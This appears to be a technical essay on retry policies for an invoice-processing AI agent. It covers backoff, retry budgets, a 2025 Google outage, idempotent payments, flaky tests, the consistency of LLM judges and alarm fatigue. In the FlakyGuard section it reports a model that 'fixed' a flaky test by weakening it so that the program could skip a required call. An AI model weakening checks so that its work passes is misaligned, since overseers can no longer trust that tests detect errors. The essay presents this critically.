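
### Four attempts at each step

Suppose the invoice agent may try each of its 20 steps up to four times, and each attempt fails 20% of the time by chance. A step gets stuck only if all four attempts fail, so the share of invoices that get stuck somewhere is

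$$1-(1-0.2^4)^{20} \approx 3\%$$

Now suppose the model makes no mistakes, but the checks on each of the 20 steps always reject 1% of valid outputs. Retrying doesn't help, and $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%, of invoices get stuck.

| Attempts allowed per step | Invoices stuck if 20% of attempts fail by chance | Invoices stuck if checks always reject 1% of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 18% |
| 2 | 56% | 18% |
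| 3 | 15% | 18% |
| 4 | 3% | 18% |

Retries make a very unreliable model usable by adding about five calls per invoice. When the checks are faulty, retries add about 5,500 useless calls a month and leave 1,800 invoices stuck. Fewer would get stuck if the rejections clustered on a few suppliers.

A real pipeline has both problems at once, and the success rate of later attempts helps to tell them apart. Suppose the checks always reject 100 of 10,000 steps, and each attempt at the others fails 20% of the time.

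| Attempt | Steps that reach it | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 79% |
| Second | 2,080 | 76% |
| Third | 496 | 64% |
| Fourth | 179 | 35% |

After the fourth attempt, 116 steps are still failing, 100 of them because of faulty checks. Faulty checks caused only 5% of the first failures, while model errors caused most of them. Faulty checks are therefore much easier to find among the steps that run out of attempts than in a sample of first failures.

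### Wrong outputs that pass

These figures ignore wrong outputs that the checks miss. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyzed a step that retries until an output passes or the attempts run out, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). If a check rejects a share $\rho$ of attempts and wrongly accepts a share $w$, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1-\rho}$$

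More retries make a step less likely to get stuck, but they don't make the accepted outputs more accurate, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

Suppose 20% of the invoice agent's attempts are wrong, and the checks catch 90% of those and reject nothing else. Then 18% of attempts fail the checks and 2% are wrong but pass, so 2.4% of accepted outputs are wrong. If each step allows up to four attempts, only 2% of invoices get stuck, but 39% of the rest contain at least one error, assuming later steps correct none. Someone who tracks only stuck invoices would think the pipeline works well.

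Liu and colleagues also derive how accurate the accepted outputs must be. If the company wants 95% of invoices to get through all 20 steps without an error, at most about one in 390 accepted outputs can be wrong, however many retries it allows. This is a worst-case result that assumes independent attempts and no later repairs. The company would need better checks or a better model to reach that accuracy.

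### Waiting between attempts

Retries work very well against brief faults in a service. If a service answers 99% of requests and its failures are independent, one retry raises the success rate to 99.99%, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*. Failures from overload are not independent, though, because every retry adds to the load.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and a second later the senders repeat them along with 10,100 new ones, so it rejects 200. A second after that, it rejects 300. New requests keep arriving at the same rate, but retries take up more and more of the server's capacity, and it may eventually crash and pass its load to others. Even a drop in new requests to 9,000 a second may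 not end the overload if much of the server's capacity goes to requests that will fail anyway.

The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program roughly doubles its wait after each failure. The wait should also include a random element, called jitter. Without it, programs whose requests failed at the same moment would wait equally long and try again together. In a common version, the wait before retry $n$ is a random time between zero and

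$$\min(M,\; b\cdot 2^{\,n-1})$$

where $b$ is the longest first wait and $M$ is a ceiling. With $b$ at one second, three retries wait up to one, two and four seconds, which adds 3.5 seconds on average. Google refers readers to a post on Amazon's architecture blog for more on backoff with jitter, and Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires backoff with jitter in every program that calls another over a network.

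Backoff spreads retries over time but does not limit their number. Google therefore recommends capping the retries of each request and setting a retry budget for the whole program, such as 60 retries a minute. Once the program has used up the budget, it does not retry further failures. A budget can also be a share of traffic, and slides from a 2018 reliability engineering conference, published by USENIX, suggest limiting retries to 10% of a program's outgoing requests. During a complete outage, a program with four attempts per request and no budget sends four times its normal traffic, while one with the 10% budget sends at most 1.11 times its normal traffic.

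The invoice company should apply such a budget only to service errors. If the model fails 20% of its attempts by chance, retries make up about 20% of all calls on an ordinary day, so a 10% budget covering all errors would block many retries that would have succeeded.

### Three layers of retries

Several parts of a system often retry independently. In Google's example, a database is overloaded, and the code in the user's browser, the frontend server and the backend server each make up to four attempts. One click can then cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database, an effect engineers call retry amplification.

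An agent can also retry at several layers. TianPan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, describes retries in the software library that sends the request, in the gateway that forwards it, and in the agent's own loop. The blog recommends at most two or three retries in total, so if the library retries three times, the gateway and the agent should not retry at all. It also describes agents that exhaust their usage allowance by retrying. The service rejects a request because the agent has reached its limit, the retries count against the same limit, and no work gets done.

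Suppose the supplier database goes down while the invoice agent is processing 100 invoices, and each of the three layers tries every request four times. The database could receive 6,400 requests instead of 100. With a 10% retry budget at every layer, it would receive at most about 137.

Retries after a failed check do not multiply in this way. The library and the gateway receive a normal reply from the model, so only the agent's loop retries when the date rule rejects it, and the date takes four calls. The company could let the library handle service errors and the agent's loop handle failed checks. But if a step both reads the page and looks up the supplier, restarting the whole step whenever the lookup fails would multiply the attempts again.

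### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Restarting a program can cause the same problem as repeating a request. Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began with a fault in Service Control, the system that checks policies and quotas when customers call Google's services. On 29 May, Google added code to it for extra quota checks. According to the incident report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the code lacked proper error handling and had no flag for turning it on gradually. Releasing it region by region exposed no problem, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change.

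Such a change at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June crashed Service Control. From 10:49, many Google Cloud and Workspace products worldwide returned more errors to customers, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), a copy of Google's first report. According to Cybersecurity News, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had a switch in place to disable the faulty code within 40, and most regions recovered within two hours.

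Recovery took longer in us-central1, one of the larger regions. As copies of Service Control restarted there, they overloaded the database table they all depended on. Google's full report, which its customer Ventrata reposted, calls this a "herd effect" and says Service Control lacked the randomized exponential backoff that would have avoided it. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases. The region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

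The outage is good evidence that a simultaneous restart can prolong a failure after engineers have fixed its cause. It is weaker evidence about how much time backoff would have saved, because us-central1 also differs from most other regions in size. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) similarly notes that outsiders don't know enough about the development to judge another claim in the report, that a feature flag would have exposed the bug before release.

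The invoice company could also cause a small herd effect if its model provider went down for an hour and the pipeline restarted several hundred waiting invoices in the same second when service returned. The pipeline should release them a few at a time, at slightly random intervals.

### What each further attempt buys

Backoff works because services recover, but whether another attempt helps a model depends on how much its success varies between attempts. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, estimated this from recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, using GPT-5. The agent had tried each of 500 software repair tasks four times. Huang averaged over every possible order of those attempts, assuming that the agent stopped at its first success. Each attempt started from the original prompt and files, without feedback on earlier failures.

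| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completed task | Price of each added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The last column divides the extra spending by the extra completions. Over 100 tasks, a fourth attempt adds $15.21 and completes 1.5 more tasks, so each extra completion costs $10.14. The average cost of $1.32 is much lower because it includes the 60 tasks that the agent completed at the first attempt. The completions added after the first attempt cost about $4.97 each on average.

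Four attempts completed 70% of the tasks, up from 59.7% after one. The second attempt solved 16% of the tasks that reached it, the third 7% and the fourth 5%. If every task had a 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would have completed 97%, but the tasks that fail once are mostly hard ones.

Huang uses an example to show why retries raise the cost per completed task. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the hard half. One attempt completes half of all tasks, but 90% of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures raises completion only to 59%. If every task had a 50% chance, the second attempt would raise completion to 75% for the same money, and the cost per completed task would not change. Huang proves that, with independent attempts of equal cost, the average cost per completion rises with the number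 of attempts whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and each further completion costs at least as much as the one before.

A company can use the last column of the table to decide how many attempts to allow. If a completed repair is worth $5, it should allow two, because the third would cost $6.96 for each extra repair. If a completed repair is worth $12, all four attempts are worthwhile.

The size of the effect varies with the work. Four attempts typically raised the cost per completion by 77% across 12 other coding setups on the same 500 tasks, and by 24% in simulated airline and telecom customer service. These estimates come from old records, and a system that passes feedback from one attempt to the next could do better. The stopping rule also assumes that the program can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded. Huang notes that passing a benchmark's tests is not the same as being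 correct, so some of the persistent failures may be correct repairs that the tests reject.

An invoice step costs far less than a software repair. In the earlier 10,000-step example, the 179 fourth attempts led to 63 passes. At one cent per call, each pass cost about three cents, compared with $6 for a person's time. Saving money is therefore a poor reason for the invoice company to stop after two attempts. Better reasons are that a step that keeps failing probably has a faulty check, and that some late passes will be wrong.

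### Failed attempts left in the conversation

Huang's agent started every attempt from scratch, but many agents keep the failed attempt in the text that the model reads next. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that this makes later attempts worse. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and every later one with a lower probability $p_1$, so the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

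$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

The formula is correct for a system that behaves this way. Yang's simulations match it, but they run the same model, so they only test the algebra. The paper proves that clearing the conversation before a retry is always better, but the proof assumes that leaving the failure in the conversation does harm.

The paper's evidence for that harm is one pair of figures from a company that sells a coding agent. The agent solved 76.1% of tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang sets $p_1$ to 11.3%, which makes the formula match the 81.2% figure almost exactly. A close match was guaranteed, because $p_1$ was the only free number and Yang chose it to fit the only remaining data point.

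Differences in task difficulty could explain the shortfall just as well. Huang found a similar shortfall in an agent that never saw its earlier failures. It succeeded on 68.5% of tasks after three attempts, when independent attempts would give 93%. Yang accepts difficulty as the explanation for two other agents that made fresh attempts. Separating the two causes would require retrying the same failed tasks with and without the failed attempt in the conversation.

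Yang's formula for the ideal number of steps in a pipeline is also unsafe to use. The derivation uses the probability that the first attempt succeeds instead of the probability that it fails, and a sign error turns a maximum into a minimum.

Clearing the conversation may still make sense when the failed attempt contains long, useless error messages. But it also removes whatever the model could have learned from the failure, and some of the experiments on re-asking found that specific feedback helps.

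*ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) describes an agent whose developer added more planning and failure recovery. The simpler version correctly answered 29 of 53 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and the expanded version answered 27. Error reports from crashed code rose from 62 to 141, mentions of failed tools from 170 to 282, and the estimated cost from $197 to $232.

Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a net difference of two that could easily be chance. The total number of attempts at the questions rose only from 57 to 58, so this is not a clean test of retries. The increase in errors is more informative, because it suggests that the additions made the agent repeat actions that could not succeed. Mittal's examples are a missing file, an unavailable provider and a command that fails every time. Google likewise advises programs not to retry permanent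 errors or malformed requests.

### Actions that may already have happened

A retry can be dangerous even when the fault is temporary. Suppose the invoice agent asks the bank to pay a supplier, and no reply arrives within the time limit. The request may have failed, or the bank may have made the payment and only the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a safer retry procedure in a simulator. When a failure leaves it unclear whether an action took effect, the program checks the outside system. It retries only if it finds that the action did not take effect, and it waits and checks again if the answer is uncertain. Every request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request and act only once.

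In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them, and other faults occurred, such as partly completed updates. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs at that level.

| | Retry at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
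| Customer task, runs with a duplicate action | 72% | 20% |
| Customer task, runs that succeeded | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice task, runs with a duplicate action | 76% | 20% |
| Invoice task, runs that succeeded | 96% | 100% |

On the invoice task, three quarters of the runs that retried immediately did something twice, but almost all ended with the records in the right state, so the success rate would have shown almost none of the problem.

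In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, one that checked and then retried succeeded in 72%, and one that retried at once succeeded in 58%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the first two results as about equal, so most of the benefit came from checking. The experiment used only one small model, and the agent that retried at once was following instructions to retry without checking, so an agent left to its own judgement might do better. A check can also miss an action that has already happened if it reads an outdated record.

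Before repeating a payment request, the invoice company's program looks for a payment with the same invoice number. The key should also come from the invoice number. If it depended partly on the time, as in the paper's design, a retry a few minutes later could get a new key, and the bank would treat the retry as a new payment.

### When a few tries are enough

Retries work better when a model often knows how to solve a task but makes mistakes, and when a reliable test can identify a correct answer. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) studied this with short programming problems. A model wrote several programs for each problem in parallel, and the system chose one that passed a set of visible tests. Hidden tests then checked whether that program was correct.

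A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to less than a tenth of its original memory, needed only two to four attempts to match a single attempt by the original on all four sets of problems. In another comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters made eight attempts at each problem, and one with 32 billion made one.

| Problem set | 7 billion parameters, eight attempts | 32 billion parameters, one attempt |
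|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model was also 1.3 to 5.9 times faster, because a graphics processor can generate several answers at once in little more time than it takes to generate one. A company that pays a provider for each call does not get this advantage. Most of the improvement came from the first few attempts. Similarly, in Huang's data, the second attempt brought 6.4 of the 10.3 points gained by four attempts.

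The test matters as much as the number of attempts. The tests the model wrote itself sometimes failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, which was the main problem on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, the model sometimes produced no correct program in many attempts.

Retries will probably help with reading the invoice total, because misreadings vary between attempts and adding up the line items is a good test. The company might therefore use a smaller, cheaper model for that step and allow three attempts. Retries are poorly suited to deciding which account a purchase belongs to, since no code can test the answer.

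### A retry policy for the invoice agent

The program can usually infer enough about the cause of a failure to choose whether to wait, resample or stop.

| What the program observes | Likely cause | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A database lookup times out, or the service reports overload | Passing fault | Wait a random, growing time and retry within the traffic budget |
| A payment or email request times out | Passing fault, but the action may have happened | Look for the payment or email before doing anything else |
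| A service refuses permission or calls the request malformed | Permanent error | Stop |
| An output fails a check, and the next output is different | Chance error by the model | Allow one or two more attempts |
| The same output fails the same check again | Faulty check or unreadable page | Hold the invoice and report the check |

One counter should cover all attempts at a step, whichever part of the system makes them. The company should also record what share of second attempts pass each check. If 76% pass, as in the example with 10,000 steps, the retries are repairing the model's mistakes. If almost none pass, an engineer should look at the rule and some of the rejected outputs before anybody raises the retry limit.

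## What a check proves when rerunning it can change the result

When an output fails the same check twice, the invoice agent's retry policy treats this as a sign of a faulty check or an unreadable page. That works for a check written in code, which normally gives the same answer each time, but a model acting as a judge may reject an output and accept it a second later. Software teams had a similar problem with flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code, long before agents.

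### Causes of flaky tests

Programmers rerun their tests after every change to a program. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, they assume the change broke something. A flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code, undermines that assumption. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) examined 201 changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, and identified the cause in 161. The table lists the three most common causes and one rarer one, each with a similar problem the invoice agent might have.

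| Cause | Fixes (of 161) | What happens in the test | Similar problem in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for a result | 74 | It uses a server's answer before the answer is ready | A check looks for an entry in the accounts before the system has saved it |
| Concurrency | 32 | Threads change shared data in an unpredictable order | Two invoices update a supplier's balance at once |
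| Test order | 19 | An earlier test leaves data behind | A note saved from one invoice affects the next |
| Time | 5 | It fails around midnight | A ban on future dates rejects a Sydney invoice until the date changes in London |

In one project, a test started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. It failed whenever the server took longer. The developers replaced the pause with a wait of up to three minutes for the server to respond.

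Of the 161 tests, 126 were flaky when first written. Running a new test many times before relying on it would therefore catch most flaky tests, and the invoice company could do the same with a new check.

A small amount of flakiness can cause a lot of trouble. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. A typical project had to pass about 1,000 tests before a release, so around 15 would fail because of flakiness. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail that Google saw after code submissions involved a flaky test.

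Luo and colleagues, citing Micco, give a much lower figure of 4.56% for the share of all test failures at Google that came from flaky tests. The two figures are compatible because a test that detects a real bug may fail hundreds of times before somebody fixes the bug, but it changes from pass to fail only once. Google later reported that about 63,000 tests, under 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a given week. This is also compatible with the 16%, since many flaky tests have a flaky run less than once a week.

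### Rerunning, quarantining, deleting and fixing

The usual remedy is to run a failed test again. Google could rerun a failed test ten times on the same code, and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. Programmers could also mark a test so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a bug makes the test fail every time, this only delays the report, for example from 15 minutes to 45 for a slow test. But if a bug makes the test fail one time in five, the test will fail three times in a row only 0.8% of the time, and the bug will probably reach customers.

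Google also automatically quarantines very flaky tests so that they no longer block anyone's work, and files a bug report asking developers to repair them. Micco acknowledges that this could easily hide a real bug in the program. Deleting the test carries the same risk and produces no bug report. In the study by Luo and colleagues, 38 of the 161 fixes changed the program as well as the test, and 94% of those fixed a real bug. Micco also reports that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later discovered that their code was wrong. Google (2016) had no accurate count of how often flakiness came from real bugs.

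Repairing the test is better, but many repairs are incomplete. All 20 fixes that added or lengthened a pause only made failures rarer, while 23 of the 42 that added a wait for a specific condition eliminated them. At Google, new flaky tests appeared about as fast as engineers repaired old ones.

*FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that uses a model to repair flaky tests. The system runs a flaky test 1,000 times to reproduce its failure and records which functions ran. The model then finds the relevant functions and proposes a repair, and the repaired test must pass 1,000 times. The system produced repairs for 47.6% of the flaky tests it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of those repairs, so about a quarter of the reproducible tests got an accepted repair.

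The system changes only test code, so it cannot fix a bug in the program itself. In one repair the paper describes, a model that saw only the test's code stopped the failures by changing the test to let the program skip a call that the test was supposed to require. Rerunning a repaired test cannot show that it still detects errors, because a test that accepts everything would also pass 1,000 times.

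Models can also write flaky tests. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026), researchers at SAP and two German universities had two models extend the tests of four database systems. The new tests were slightly more likely to be flaky than the existing ones, and 72 of the 115 flaky tests they inspected relied on an order of results that the database did not guarantee. When the researchers planted a flaky condition in the existing tests, the models copied it into two thirds of the new tests for SAP's database and half of those for MySQL. The invoice company should therefore correct its date rule before asking a model to write more checks based on the old ones.

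Reading a test's code is a poor substitute for rerunning it. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026), three models did only slightly better than guessing at identifying flaky tests from the test code alone, and their answers varied between runs even when they always chose the most probable token.

### The output, the check and the environment

A programmer who reruns a flaky test keeps the code the same. In an agent pipeline, "trying again" may mean several different things, for example when a judge has rejected the account that the model chose for an invoice.

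| What the program repeats | What may differ | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| A code check on the saved output | Outside data, such as the supplier database | The environment has probably changed |
| The judge on the saved output | The judge's verdict | One of the two verdicts is wrong, or the case is borderline |
| The whole step, followed by the judge | The output and the verdict | Almost nothing about the rejected output |

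Researchers measuring a judge therefore keep the output fixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, has the judge assess each response five times on the same criterion with the same settings.

Regenerating a rejected output takes another model call and makes the log misleading. Suppose 1% of the model's 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 5% of valid outputs and passes 10% of wrong ones. It raises 585 alarms, of which 495 are false. If the program regenerates all 585 and the new outputs are as accurate as the original 10,000, about 550 will pass. The log will record about 550 successful repairs, although only 90 of the rejected outputs were wrong.

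### Three runs of one judge

Running the same judge three times on the saved output can reduce its errors, depending on how the program combines the verdicts. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate of a single run and $m$ its miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. If the errors in the three runs are independent, accepting the output when any run passes it gives

$$\text{false alarms} = f^3, \qquad \text{misses} = 1-(1-m)^3$$

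and a majority vote gives

$$\text{false alarms} = 3f^2-2f^3, \qquad \text{misses} = 3m^2-2m^3$$

The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| When the program accepts the output | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single run passes it | 5% | 10% | 495 | 10 |
| Any of three runs passes it | 0.01% | 27% | 1 | 27 |
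| At least two of three pass it | 0.7% | 2.8% | 72 | 3 |
| All three pass it | 14% | 0.1% | 1,412 | 0 |

Google reports a test failure only after three failures in a row, so one pass is enough to clear the test. This works well for tests because a bug usually makes them fail every time, so the miss rate stays close to zero. For a judge that misses 10% of errors by chance on each run, the same rule nearly triples the misses. The invoice system of Omran and colleagues has this weakness too, because it reports a violation only when three runs agree.

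A majority vote of three runs improves both rates, and the third run is needed only when the first two disagree. That would happen for about 10% of outputs here, so the company would pay for about 21,000 calls instead of 10,000.

### Errors that repeat

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, but the judge reads the same output and instructions every time. If its instructions don't mention credit notes, it may reject every credit note, however many times the check runs. Suppose four fifths of the judge's errors repeat in this way and the rest are random. One run still has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, but running the judge three times now helps much less.

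| When the program accepts the output | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three runs passes it | 4.0% | 13.9% |
| At least two of three pass it | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| All three pass it | 7.0% | 8.0% |

Published measurements suggest that real judges make both kinds of error. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times on the same material. When the models judged which of two chatbots had answered better, or whether they had tied, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

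They also had the models judge whether summaries matched the original articles. Qwen's accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching summaries, was 79.4% with one run and 80.6% with a majority vote of three. If its errors had been independent and equally common for both kinds of summary, the vote would have reached about 89%, so most of its errors must have repeated across runs. The other two models gained 2.3 and 2.5 points from voting. When the models always chose the most probable token, which should make them repeat their verdicts, their accuracy was slightly lower than in a single ordinary run.

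In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. About a third of the pairs always got the same verdict, while for 28%, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Always taking the most probable token reduced the average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. It took 11 votes to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, but that majority could itself be wrong. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

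The study is small, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are also old. A current model that checks whether an invoice number matches the page would probably give much more consistent results, but the company would have to measure that.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about as much as

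$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

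The company can find out whether its judge's errors repeat or vary by running it five times on each of a few hundred saved outputs with known answers. If the verdict is wrong all five times, more votes won't help, and the company should rewrite the instructions or replace the judge with a code check. If the verdict varies, voting may help. A judge that always gives the same verdict could be wrong every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise measures agreement with human ratings separately from agreement between repeated runs.

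### Outputs with several right answers

The comparison with flaky tests is weaker when an output has more than one right answer. A unit test normally compares the result with a single expected value. Some programs can correctly behave in several ways, and a test that accepts only some of those ways is flaky even though the program is right. Luo and colleagues found three concurrency fixes that widened a test's condition to accept every valid behavior. A programmer can usually list those behaviors, but not every acceptable email to a supplier about a disputed invoice.

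A judge's changing verdict may reflect a real ambiguity. Suppose an invoice gives a single price for a printer and three years of maintenance. One accountant might record it all as equipment, and another might divide it between equipment and services. The model may choose differently on each attempt, and the judge may accept either choice on one run and reject it on the next. A two-to-one vote doesn't show that the losing answer was wrong. In Kohli's data, too, people disagreed strongly about many items, so some of the models' "errors" were answers that a sizeable minority had given.

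The company can reduce the problem by asking the judge a narrower question. "Does this account break any of these five rules?" depends less on the judge's preference than "Is this the best account?", so the verdict is less likely to change between runs. If it still changes, someone in accounting should look at the invoice. If that person would accept either account, the rule should allow both.

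## How people respond to frequent false alarms

The argument against strict checks often assumes that real people, like the invented engineer who commented out the date rule, stop trusting a check that is usually wrong and then ignore it or turn it off. Studies by psychologists, hospitals, aviation authorities and software companies support this claim in some settings and contradict it in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people can see for themselves if an alarm is right.

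### Responding to some alarms and not others

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

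Matching, which means responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is usually a mistake, though it feels reasonable. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

Investigating only a share of alarms equal to the check's precision loses more money when precision is low but errors cost a lot. The invoice company's check raised 109 alarms a month, nine of them real, and investigating all of them saved $2,046 a month when an uncaught error cost $300. A reviewer who matched the 8% precision would investigate about nine alarms a month, find fewer than one real error on average, and save about $160.

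Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with a total of 256 people. Participants used an alarm system in a quality-control task while also doing other work. The researchers set the alarms' precision at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% by changing how often real faults occurred. When participants could not verify alarms and precision was 50% or lower, most left a significant number unanswered.

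In the next experiment, participants could compare each alarm with the underlying data, although this took time away from their other task. They ignored far fewer alarms than before. The improvement depended on how much other work they had, but not on how much effort the comparison took.

A reviewer who sees the scanned invoice next to the rejected date can tell in seconds whether the alarm is false, so the company should always show both. But this may help less on the evening of the payment run, when the reviewer has dozens of other invoices to handle.

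### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect automatic aid. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to how often the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that level, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

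Wickens and Dixon's 70% level is the share of all the aid's verdicts that were right, including the times it correctly gave no alarm, rather than the share of alarms that were true. The invoice company's check is right on 99% of outputs because it correctly passes nearly 9,900 valid ones, even though only 8% of its alarms are real. It is well above the 70% level, but that doesn't show whether anyone will keep reading its alarms.

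Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They dropped some studies that lacked a proper comparison, added others, and measured how much the aid changed performance instead of only whether the change was significant. Across 34 comparisons, they found a similar crossover of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its precision.

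Some of their data show why. The effect in the table is the average change in performance divided by the spread between measurements. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large. Each study measured performance in two ways.

| Task | Verdicts that were right | Precision | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 75% | 23% | +1.02 and +1.84 |
| Artificial detection task | 95% | 40% | +0.43 and +0.50 |
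| Flying, with an aid prone to false alarms | 60% | 56% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Flying, with an aid prone to misses | 60% | 100% | −1.01 and +0.37 |

In the visual search task, more than three quarters of the alarms were false, but the aid still helped a great deal. The flying task gives the best support for the argument against noisy checks, because its two aids were equally accurate and the one that raised false alarms did much more harm. In that study, the aids supported a secondary task.

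Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse on average. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without them there would be no crossover to calculate, so the 70% figure is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a check.

A bad aid can also do harm because people trust it too much. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even if they would do better ignoring it. At the invoice company, a reviewer might "correct" a valid invoice because the check rejected it.

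### Hospital monitors

The best-known counts of false alarms come from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were only text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

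Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, comparing the heart signal with other measurements such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 alarms that correctly signaled ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. A check in the invoice agent could likewise be accurate but of little use if it reported a one-cent rounding difference hundreds of times a month.

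Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Investigators blamed alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues also write that staff sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient or disable them permanently, and that US authorities have warned of deaths from silenced monitors. These warnings justify concern, but they don't show how often this happens or how much it depends on the share of false alarms.

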